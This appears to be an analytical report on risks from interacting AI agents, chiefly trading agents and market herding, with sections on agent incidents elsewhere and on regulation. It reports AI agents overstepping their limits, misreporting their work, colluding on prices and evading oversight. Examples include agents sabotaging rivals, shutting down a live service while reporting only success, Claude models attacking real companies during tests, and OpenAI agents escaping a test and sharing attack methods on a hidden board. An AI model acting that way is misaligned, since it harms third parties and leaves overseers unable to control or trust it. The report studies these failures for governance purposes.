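Customers can choose among several models, but OpenAI's GPT-Luna is free until the end of the year, which gives many people a reason to pick the same one. In Wang and Saxena's crash simulation, an earlier version of Luna usually sold after a bad headline but not in response to falling prices alone. If the current version responds similarly, customers who use it would add little selling to an ordinary sell-off but a lot to one that starts with a false report.

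The agents can also use the same data sources. Robinhood sells subscriptions to outside data services that plug into an agent, including an $8-a-month "Viral Stocks Detector" that tracks social media discussion of stocks. Subscribers' agents would get the same information about popular stocks, possibly at the same time.

Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that will repeat an instruction on a schedule, for example by checking the market every morning. In the simulated crash, it took more agents to bring down the price when each decided on its own cycle. If many customers chose the same morning schedule, their agents would decide at the same time and some of that protection would be lost. Robinhood also suggests running a Loop overnight while the customer sleeps. An overnight Loop is of little use if the customer has to wake up to approve its trades, so customers have a reason to turn approval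 off.

Some investors may connect trading software from published research to a broker. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the code of seven academic trading agents. None enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model, and none included code to send orders to a broker. Anyone who wants to trade with one has to write that connection and add the limits. The most widely used academic design has over 100,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, which indicates interest in the design but not how many people trade with it.

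### How many accounts there are

Robinhood announced in September that over 150,000 customers "have opened agentic trading accounts". Wang and Saxena and 卜 repeat the company's count, so they do not confirm it independently. The count may include customers who opened accounts out of curiosity and never used them. Even if all the accounts were active, their owners would make up only about 0.6 per cent of Robinhood's funded customers.

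These customers had all connected outside agents. The announcement described the in-app agents as "coming soon", although an article that day was titled *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. According to Finder, the company later reported about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading in total. If each use were a one-dollar order, trading would reach that total in under eight weeks, so most of the activity must be agents looking things up.

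The later figures come to about $8,000 of trading per account since the launch, counting both purchases and sales. That is well below the $30,000 that each simulated agent held in a single stock. In the main version of the simulation, the market crashed when agents sold somewhere between $4 million and $6 million of shares within four minutes. If each real account sold $8,000, it would take 500 to 750 accounts to sell that much, or less than 0.4 per cent of the total. In the version with a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents held $45 million of the stock. It would take about 5,600 real accounts, nearly 3 per cent of the total, to hold that much of the same stock at $8,000 each.

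An average can hide a few very large accounts, and the total includes options and cryptocurrencies. Still, the calculation suggests that Robinhood's agents are too small a group to crash a heavily traded stock by themselves. They could more plausibly crash a thinly traded stock that had become popular with agents, although 500 owners would still have to sell within minutes of one another. Customers of other brokers could add to the number of sellers. Finder reports that Webull also lets customers connect outside agents, including for futures, and that Public and SoFi have AI tools in their own apps.

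### Contests with real money

In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the company Nof1, six leading language models traded real money in cryptocurrency perpetuals. These are futures contracts with no expiry date, which traders can buy or sell with borrowed money. At each turn, a model chose what to trade, how much and with how much leverage. It also gave its reasons, rated its own confidence and set out how it planned to close the position. Ren and colleagues report that most of the models lost money over the short season, and that the models that sounded more confident did not do better. In one test, a model's displayed reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

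Such a contest has an advantage over a simulation because the models faced real prices and real losses, and the blockchain kept a record of their trades that they could not alter. But with one account per model, nobody can tell a good trader from a lucky one. Suppose a leveraged account traded without skill typically gains or loses 5 per cent a day. Over 20 days, chance alone will typically move it up or down by 5 × √20, or about 22 per cent.

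Other tests have had the same problem. In *DeepFund*, one of the studies that Ren and colleagues cover, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, but the period was bad for most investors, with the S&P 500 falling by 6.9 per cent. In *NextFund*, the ranking of the models changed from quarter to quarter.

Six accounts are also too few to measure herding. If six traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the share of buyers will differ from half by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points for 100 traders. All six will make the same choice about once in 32 rounds. A contest would need many accounts and many rounds to distinguish herding from coincidence, and even then the models might agree because they had all analyzed the market correctly.

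Tests with more varied set-ups give mixed evidence on how alike AI agents trade. According to Ren and colleagues, *LiveTradeBench* found that models traded in distinct and stable styles, and *Agent Market Arena* found that an agent's design affected its profits more than the choice of model did. Both results suggest that agents in use may trade less alike than the identical copies in many experiments. However, Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the standard formula for averaging similar forecasts, that implies a correlation of nearly 0.7 between their errors. A broker's customers differ in their instructions as well as their models, and none of these results shows how much that reduces the similarity between their agents' trades.

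A contest also cannot show what happens when agents make up a large part of the market. Unless their accounts are enormous, six traders in a busy market barely move the price, so they hardly affect one another. When one model sells into a falling market, it loses or saves its own money, and the other traders absorb the sale.

### Use inside financial firms

Banks and trading firms control far more money than small investors, but Breeden reported that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research. An agent that summarises company reports cannot send a mistaken order, though it can still influence prices if many traders rely on the same summary. The trading records would not show that an agent was involved.

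Surveys of "AI use" therefore provide little information about trading unless they include separate questions about it. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found that 72 per cent of US banks lacked either a way to switch off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures. The finding concerns AI models in general, so a bank could be counted because of a customer-service chatbot. The figure does not measure how many banks let an agent place orders.

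### Losses and interaction failures

The losses in Alpha Arena are real, but a trader can lose money on a leveraged bet without any interaction failure. To show that one had occurred, an investigator would need evidence that the agents' responses to one another caused or worsened the harm. Studies of agents in use have not looked for such evidence. Ren and colleagues found that researchers study risks to the whole market almost entirely in simulations, and study breakdowns mainly by attacking agents on purpose, less through ordinary events such as an outage or a supplier's update to its model. This research therefore gives no basis for estimating how often deployed agents cause accidents, whether individually or together.

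A small interaction failure could also pass unnoticed. Suppose a little-known share falls by 6 per cent in four minutes while 600 agents sell it, 300 through Robinhood, 200 through Webull and 100 through other brokers. Each broker sees at most a few hundred small orders, all permitted and within their customers' limits. The exchange sees a fall and a recovery. The order records show what was sold and when, but not that the sellers were using the same model or had read the same false headline.

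### The missing records

Ren and colleagues checked studies for five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading decision: the information the agent had and when it arrived, its reasoning, the link between its intention and the order, the exact model and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five. Alpha Arena was among the closest, recording everything except the exact model and settings and any human intervention.

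Reconstructing a market event is harder still, because it takes records from many agents. No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed had measured herding in live trading by agents or recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. US lawmakers asked the SEC about herding by these agents in June 2026, but nobody can measure it without those records. The table shows what an investigation of the 600 sellers would require.

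| Record | What it would show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' orders from every broker, on one clock | Whether agents sold together, and in what order | Brokers and exchanges |
| Model version and settings | Whether the sellers shared a model | AI company, or the broker for in-app agents |
| Customer's instructions | Whether the sellers had similar orders | Customer and AI company |
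| News and prices received, with times | Whether agents reacted to a headline or to the fall | AI company and data suppliers |
| The agent's memory | Whether it acted on an old mistake | AI company or customer |
| Approvals and changes by people | Whether a person released the order | Broker and customer |

With orders from all the brokers, researchers could apply the herding measure developed for fund managers. A high figure would show that the agents had traded together, but not why. Records of when each agent received news and prices would help explain the reason. If 500 agents sold right after reading a headline, before the price had moved, they were responding to the same input. If 50 sold after reading it and the other 550 sold one after another as the price dropped, their sales were probably triggering more sales.

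A reviewer could test that explanation by rerunning the agents with the headline removed. The test works best if the agents give the same answer each time, and many do not. Ren and colleagues describe a study that ran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions in 50 to 96 per cent of cases. A single rerun in which an agent holds its shares is therefore weak evidence that the headline made it sell. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent sold in nine of ten reruns with the headline and one of ten without it. The reviewer would also need the original version of the model, which may be unavailable because AI companies update the models they host.

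Some of these records may not last long enough for an inquiry. 卜 reports that Robinhood has agreements under which the AI companies keep no data from its in-app agents. This protects customers' privacy, but only Robinhood or the customer could later supply the conversation behind a trade. Robinhood evidently keeps some of this material, since Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. That is enough to settle a dispute over one account, but to find out whether hundreds of agents at several brokers sold for the same reason, someone would have to collect records from every broker and match the times to within a few seconds.

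## Evidence from AI agents outside finance

In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon offered the same biology textbook for $24 million, because each kept adjusting its price in response to the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the case as amusing and harmless. Very simple rules can produce such a result. If, for example, one program always charges 25 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1 per cent less than the first, each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $24 million within 60 rounds.

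The same kind of runaway feedback occurs in a cascade of loss limits, but a shopper can ignore an absurdly priced book. Other agents now write software, book rooms and bargain over second-hand goods, and their failures may be harder to ignore.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

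| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents choose actions that do not fit together |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | The agents miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Usually competing | The agents cooperate where people want them to compete |

Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility, so it could include funds that ruin one another by selling at their loss limits. The pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts are a case of collusion. Hammond and colleagues list the 2010 flash crash under two "risk factors", mechanisms that can cause harm whatever the agents' goals, rather than under any of the three categories.

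One is destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops. The other is network effects, which include errors that spread from agent to agent and failures that many agents share because they run on the same few models. These mechanisms are more useful than the three-way classification for understanding interaction failures, because the traders' goals explain little about why prices collapsed that afternoon.

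Hammond and colleagues measured how errors spread by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. It got about 96 per cent right at first but less than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept.

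Two more of their seven risk factors matter here. Agents may hold different information, and operators may keep whichever agents perform best for them, even if this harms other people. The remaining three concern trust and binding commitments, abilities or goals that appear only in groups of agents, and security against attack.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

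### The driving experiment

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In a simulation, an ambulance approached two cars from behind on a two-lane road. Another model described the scene in words, and each driving model chose a move, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed.

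The cars failed in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5 per cent. Two copies of GPT-3.5 without the special training failed in 2 of 40, or 5 per cent. A failure meant that the cars' conflicting moves blocked the ambulance's path, not that any vehicles crashed.

The researchers built the disagreement into the training, so the 77.5 per cent does not estimate how often real cars would fail. They also compared the mixed pair only with untrained models. A pair of cars trained on the same rules would have shown whether the clash of rules caused all the failures or the training itself made the models worse drivers. The cars could not talk to each other, and Hammond and colleagues accept that the simulation left out complex sensors and continuous steering.

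The untrained cars probably did well because they were copies of one model and tended to choose the same side. Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice, but it does harm when they need to act differently, as in the simulated crash, where they all sold together.

### Agents that share code, rooms and queues

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example of harm from agents behaving alike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

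Asking again is sensible for a single agent whose job is to wait, but when every agent does it, the queue becomes useless for all of them. This is one of the clearest interaction failures outside finance. The figures come from a single run, so they do not show how often it would happen.

The agents can make surprisingly similar decisions. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

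The company also gave agents conflicting orders. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted harmful code disguised as a rival's work.

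Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking the others out or did not settle. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. The agents typically explained their orders, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

This only partly counts against the prediction that conflict will worsen as models improve, because some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. On a system that people were using, the lockout could already have done damage. Both the people and the agents were at fault, since the people had given contradictory orders and the agents responded with sabotage nobody had asked for. A well-designed agent would have stopped to ask much sooner.

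An agent can cause harm that the person who instructed it doesn't see. *ClashBench* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on an available graphics processor. The processor was already running a live service, so the agent shut the service down, started its own job and reported only that training was running. In another test, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. It cancelled a team's regular meeting to get the only suitable room, then reported that it had booked the room and sent the invitations. An operator who relied on either agent's report would have been satisfied with the result. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

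### Agents that buy and sell goods

*BazaarBench* (2026) tested 100 agents that traded with one another for 30 simulated days in a market for goods sold between private individuals. The agents had ordinary instructions and faced no deadline or attacker. The researchers tracked each failure through five stages. The table gives the number of cases that reached the second stage and the number that reached the fifth.

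| Failure | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcommitting | 150, then 141 | 157, then 144 | 81, then 65 |
| Dealing in goods the seller does not own | 56, then 28 | 37, then 17 | 225, then 37 |
| Closing a deal too early | 156, then 88 | 519, then 321 | 96, then 49 |
| Mishandling personal information | 2,052, then 49 | 526, then 8 | 311, then 76 |
| Trusting unverified claims | 13, then 0 | 274, then 0 | 10, then 0 |

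Most cases of overcommitting were carried through to completion, whereas most problems with personal information stopped earlier. Bargaining with several others at once may have contributed to the overcommitting, since an agent doing so can easily promise too much. Most of the other failures look like mistakes an agent could make with a single customer. The table gives totals from one market per model, and an agent that trades more has more chances to fail, so the totals cannot be used to rank the models.

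Experiments on how agents set prices give conflicting results. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), by contrast, sellers undercut one another until prices fell below what the goods cost them.

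Buyers lose in the first case and sellers in the second, though buyers may also lose later if the sellers go out of business. A regulator who watched only for high prices would miss the second problem. Since the two markets had different rules, the results do not show which outcome is more likely in a real market.

### When a group does worse than one agent

Most of these experiments do not include an agent working alone for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from the group. Anthropic made that comparison in a test where four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent should have been enough to show that the other was better.

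Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent of trials. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence. The groups failed to share it or to trust the one agent that had it, a problem that testing a single agent would not have revealed.

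*Worse Together* (2026) found a similar loss. Across four environments, agents that each worked for a different user often did worse than one coordinator working for everyone. Some agents took part less and less, some left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached the agent or had no effect on it. The size of the gap depended on the model and the task, and in some cases the separate agents did better. Giving the group a leader or extra guidance could restore its performance, but people sharing a workspace may not have either.

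Groups do better when the agents don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately, but they also processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so an operator would gain by using both.

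### An attack that was supposed to be a simulation

A single agent can also do real damage. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests.

In each case, the models were instructed to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information, a common exercise called capture the flag. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the internet.

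Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one incident in which the fictional target of an evaluation had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise and attacked it. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was online, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model attacked another company but stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon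 its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

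Each run involved one copy of Claude working alone, so these were not interaction failures. They are closer to the trading orders that lacked a limit the operator took for granted. The people who set up the tests relied on a closed network, just as a Citigroup trader in 2018 relied on a matching sale. Unlike the trading software, which had no way to detect the missing limit, Claude had plenty of evidence that it was missing but explained that evidence away.

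### What markets have that other settings lack

The table compares a stock market with two of the settings in these experiments and incidents.

| Feature | Stock market | Shared code or office system | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Often hours |
| Reversibility | Prices can recover, but sellers keep their losses | Backups restore code, but not a missed meeting or an interrupted service | Nobody can recall stolen data |
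| Central records | Exchanges record every order and trade | The owner can keep logs, if agents leave them intact | None |
| Power to halt everything | The exchange | The system's owner | None |
| Price that draws in buyers after a fall | Yes, if they have money and time | None | None |

Harm that unfolds slowly should give people more time to step in, but only if somebody is watching. The Claude runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, far longer than a flash crash, yet Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them.

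Markets have an unusual advantage in the last row, because traders can profit by buying when a price has fallen too far. An agent gains no such reward by waiting when a queue is overloaded. If each request carried a small fee, asking 30 times a second would soon become expensive. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar charges for important systems, like the congestion charges some cities impose on drivers. They also propose ways to undo agents' actions, which would help with a cancelled meeting but not with a stolen password.

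Wang and Saxena point out that trading agents affect one another mainly through prices, which everyone can see, while agents on other platforms exchange messages or share a memory. An exchange can see a price fall and stop trading, but a false or malicious message may pass through several companies' systems without any of them seeing its whole path. If each recipient passes the message to more than one new agent on average, it can keep spreading until there are no agents left to reach.

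Some shared systems, however, are easier to control than a market. A company that owns its codebase can see every agent's changes, restore an earlier version and stop all the agents. Agents that act for many owners across the internet are harder to control, because nobody has the authority or the records to do the same.

### From group failures to catastrophe

Some researchers argue that failures of this kind could eventually threaten humanity's survival. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a page from 2024 by Grace and two colleagues, gives a short version. Advanced AI may create or worsen situations in which competing agents are driven to outcomes that none of them wants, such as arms races. Combined with the mechanisms that Hammond and colleagues describe, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

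1. People will give AI agents control in areas where a failure can cause enormous harm, such as weapons or power grids.
2. Even agents that each serve their operators well will sometimes produce results that no operator wants.
3. Shared models and feedback will make some of these failures large and sudden.
4. In some cases nobody will be able to stop or reverse the harm in time.
5. Therefore, such a failure could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

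The second premise has the most support, from the flash crash and the experiments with queues and group decisions. The first premise is a forecast. Hammond and colleagues report that companies already offer language models for military planning. They also describe a simulation in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five of the tested models escalated conflicts in some form, even from a neutral start. But advising a commander in a simulation is very different from controlling weapons, and people can refuse to hand over that control.

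A real incident now provides some evidence for the third premise. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents set up a hidden message board and used it to share methods of attack. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents rebuilt it.

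It is unclear how much the agents changed one another's behaviour. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests, and the agents sought only the answers to their test. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves without permission, but it is weak evidence that groups of agents drift toward more dangerous goals.

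The fourth premise is false for a codebase with backups and an attentive owner, but plausible for weapons that respond faster than people can.

AI Impacts raises an objection to the whole argument, which is that it knows of no case in which such dynamics led to an outcome anywhere near that bad. The flash crash largely reversed within minutes, and the Claude incidents harmed a handful of organisations. AI might also improve matters. For example, it could show countries who is ahead in an arms race, which may give them less reason to keep racing.

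The usual reply is that the record comes from a world with few capable agents. Group failures can also have a tipping point, as in the simulated stock market, so a good record with few agents may be falsely reassuring. Anderson adds that a shared environment could make many agents go wrong together, for example through a hidden trigger in shared code.

This reply weakens the objection but does not establish the conclusion, because a tipping point for a crash is not the same as one for a catastrophe. The simulated agents could sell only the shares they held, which limited the damage however strongly they reacted to one another. Since a group of agents can destroy only what its members can reach, the first and fourth premises are decisive. Both depend largely on what people allow agents to control and whether people can still stop the agents.

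Harm could also build up gradually, without a sudden failure. AI Impacts imagines companies that use AI to find pesticides that are more effective but whose harms are harder to trace. A company that doesn't sell them loses customers to one that does, so every company may end up selling them, even if most would prefer a rule against it. A circuit breaker would not help in this case, because the harm grows a little with each sale.

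## How the risk is assessed for deployed agents

Trading firms test their own software, AI companies test their own models, and financial supervisors have begun to simulate markets full of agents. All of them struggle to find failures caused by interactions between agents in advance, because the agents belong to different firms and nobody has all of them to test.

### What trading firms must test

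The most detailed rules are in the EU's Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), which has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Britain kept it in its own law when it left the EU. Before a firm releases an algorithm, it must check that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, keeps working in a stressed market and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm runs these tests away from the live market, and someone chosen by senior management must approve the release. The algorithm then starts under preset limits, such as caps on the size of its orders and the number of exchanges it can use.

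Once the algorithm is trading, software must check the price, value and volume of each order before it goes out. Staff monitor the trading live and receive alerts within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its waiting orders at once. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to keep an inventory of their algorithms.

The main American rule, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. It mostly covers trading orders and includes little about how a firm should test the program that produces them.

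| | EU and Britain (RTS 6) | United States (Rule 15c3-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers with access to an exchange |
| Tests before release | Behaviour, connection to the exchange, stressed markets | Not specified |
| Checks on each order | Price, value, volume, number of messages | Credit or capital limits, price, size, duplicates |
| Way to stop trading | A function that cancels all waiting orders | Automatic rejection of orders over a limit |
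| Yearly review | Self-assessment with a stress test | Review with the chief executive's certificate |

These rules address mistaken orders and faulty software, the faults behind the losses at Citigroup and Knight Capital.

### Why a firm's own test misses the market's reaction

The yearly stress test under RTS 6 checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice their peak activity from the past six months. If the firm sent and received at most 5 million messages in a day during that period, it has to show that its systems can handle 10 million. The test may reveal an overloaded server, but every agent in the simulated flash crash would have passed it, because each made one decision every four minutes and sent an ordinary sell order.

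Measuring the algorithm's effect on the price does not help much either. In the earlier example with 1,000 funds, the price fell by about $5 if each fund's sale lowered it by 0.8 cents, and by $11 if each sale lowered it by 1 cent. To tell these two cases apart, a fund testing its own sale would have to measure a difference of 0.2 cents in a moving market. It would also have to know the other funds' loss limits, which are private.

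Even inside one company, testing systems separately can miss problems in how they interact. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems this way. The bank could have tested them together because it owned them all, but it has no right to run a competitor's agent, so it can't test its systems with that agent in the same way.

Language models also make the single-firm test harder. An agent may sell in one run and hold in the next, even in the same situation, so one safe result means little. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent gives a dangerous answer less than 1 per cent of the time in that situation, a firm needs about 300 test runs without a dangerous answer. The model may also change after testing. Members of a British advisory group of banks, technology companies and academics noted that the parts of an AI system can be updated independently of one another, according to the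 Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. A firm has to retest an algorithm after substantially changing it, but its supplier could alter the model behind an agent while the firm's own code stays the same.

### What AI developers test

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Their safety frameworks state which abilities they treat as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covers harmful manipulation. Both frameworks set thresholds for what a model could do or help somebody do, but neither sets one for how similarly thousands of copies behave or how they affect a market.

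Developers run some tests on groups of agents. In one, reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants when it was instructed to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents, runs a contest in which models from different developers operate competing vending machines. It reported that Opus 4.6 got its rivals to agree on prices.

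The vending contest resembles the pricing experiments and shows that mixing models from different companies is practical, but it has too few agents to measure herding. Anthropic's experiments with shared code and overloaded queues used larger groups, but all the agents were Anthropic's own models and none traded shares.

A developer could also test markets that mix several companies' models. This requires no special access, since its competitors sell their models to the public, but the number of simulations grows quickly. Ten models make 120 possible groups of three. Testing each group against five shocks, with 20 runs per shock, takes 12,000 simulated markets, and the results are out of date when one of the ten companies releases a new model.

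Developers also do not know what instructions operators will give, and one sentence in a prompt can change how an agent responds to a falling price. It may be more useful for developers to publish how their models respond to a standard set of market situations, including how often separate copies of a model give the same answer. A broker could then see which models sell whenever prices fall.

British regulation may apply directly to some developers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. AI companies could fall within the rules as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments and take investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). That would clarify who is responsible for some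 of the agents, but each regulated developer would still see only its own agents.

### A method for analysing groups of agents

Before their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a method for organisations that run several agents together. Suppose a bank has four agents built on the same model. One reads the news, another values companies, a third trades, and the last checks each trade against the bank's limits.

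The bank first looks for six kinds of failure. The examples apply each kind to its four agents.

| Failure | How it could happen at the bank |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The news agent misreads a profit figure and the other agents build on the error |
| Communication failure | The valuation agent gives a price in pounds and the trading agent reads it as dollars |
| Monoculture collapse | All four agents misunderstand the same headline because they share a model |
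| Conformity bias | The checking agent approves a doubtful trade because the others agree on it |
| Deficient theory of mind | The trading agent wrongly assumes that the checking agent knows about an earlier order |
| Mixed motives | The trading agent, which the bank judges on profit, splits an order to get it past the checking agent |

The bank then gathers evidence about each failure. It can simulate the system, study records of the agents' behavior, run standard benchmarks, and have people deliberately try to make the agents fail (red teaming). A simulation may be unrealistic, and records from ordinary days contain few emergencies, so evidence of a weakness is stronger when both show it.

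The tests also run in stages. The bank might begin with invented companies and prices, then use live prices with imaginary money, then let the agents trade a small sum, and only later give them a full account. At each stage, it asks whether the results are likely to hold in the next one, where a mistake costs more. For instance, if the checking agent catches every bad order in a simulation with clean data, the bank still has to find out whether it does so when data arrive late.

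This method would have caught some faults like Citigroup's, because it follows errors from one part of a system to the next. It is limited to "governed" systems, as the title states, in which an organisation controls its agents and how it deploys them. The bank cannot put a competitor's trading agent through the same stages, and no organisation has that control over the agents in a stock market.

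### How officials came to see the risk

Supervisors can assess risk across firms. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank did not currently see the use of AI in markets as a systemic risk, meaning a danger to the financial system as a whole. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported that Hall mentioned herding and closer links between sectors as potential risks, and said the job at that point was to monitor.

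Thirteen months later, Hall sounded more worried, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The two statements are compatible, because the first was about what the Bank could see at the time and the second was about what agents could do. Hall had already warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude undetected or make markets more volatile. By 2026, the technology had advanced and its use had grown. Seers (2026) reported in June that a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had found that 52 per cent of finance firms already used agentic AI.

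A survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October 2026, separates agents by how much they can do alone, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

| Use of AI agents | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Working with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Working with broad autonomy | 2% |

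The percentages add up to 150, so many firms must have reported more than one kind. They are shares of firms, not of money, so a firm whose agent answers customers' emails counts the same as one whose agent trades bonds. Traders do not expect to hand over trading to agents soon. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though traders have an obvious interest in saying so.

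According to Business Quarter's account of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. It also described a form of interaction failure, warning that agents could amplify volatility and speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system does what its operator intended.

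The warning about deposits extends the problem beyond trading. If a million customers each had an agent that moved £5,000 to whichever bank looked safest, one alarming report could lead the agents to move £5 billion in minutes. A sound bank could then run short of cash even though each customer was acting sensibly.

### What supervisors ask of firms

Much of the official guidance still focuses on single firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June 2026. According to Business Quarter, it covers 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm could follow all 12 and its agent could still be one of several hundred that sell at the same time.

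Breeden said in the speech of 30 June that the question is now both whether firms can use models well and whether the system can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours". Breeden added that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. That month, US lawmakers asked the SEC about herding, which also concerns the market as a whole rather than single firms.

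The British advisory group reached a similar view that June. Its members distinguished contagion that everyone can see from contagion that stays hidden. If an AI supplier's service fails, trouble may spread in minutes and is obvious. If models at many firms make the same small error, it may show up only when somebody compares the firms. Members suggested four steps for handling the failure of a novel AI system, which could apply to the case of 600 agents selling a little-known share:

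1. Identify the type of failure. Are the agents reacting to a false headline or to one another's sales?
2. Detect it from signals that people can observe, such as an unusual number of sell orders from accounts with agents.
3. Decide the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, such as order times and the news that each agent received.
4. Apply controls agreed beforehand, such as a freeze on new orders from those agents.

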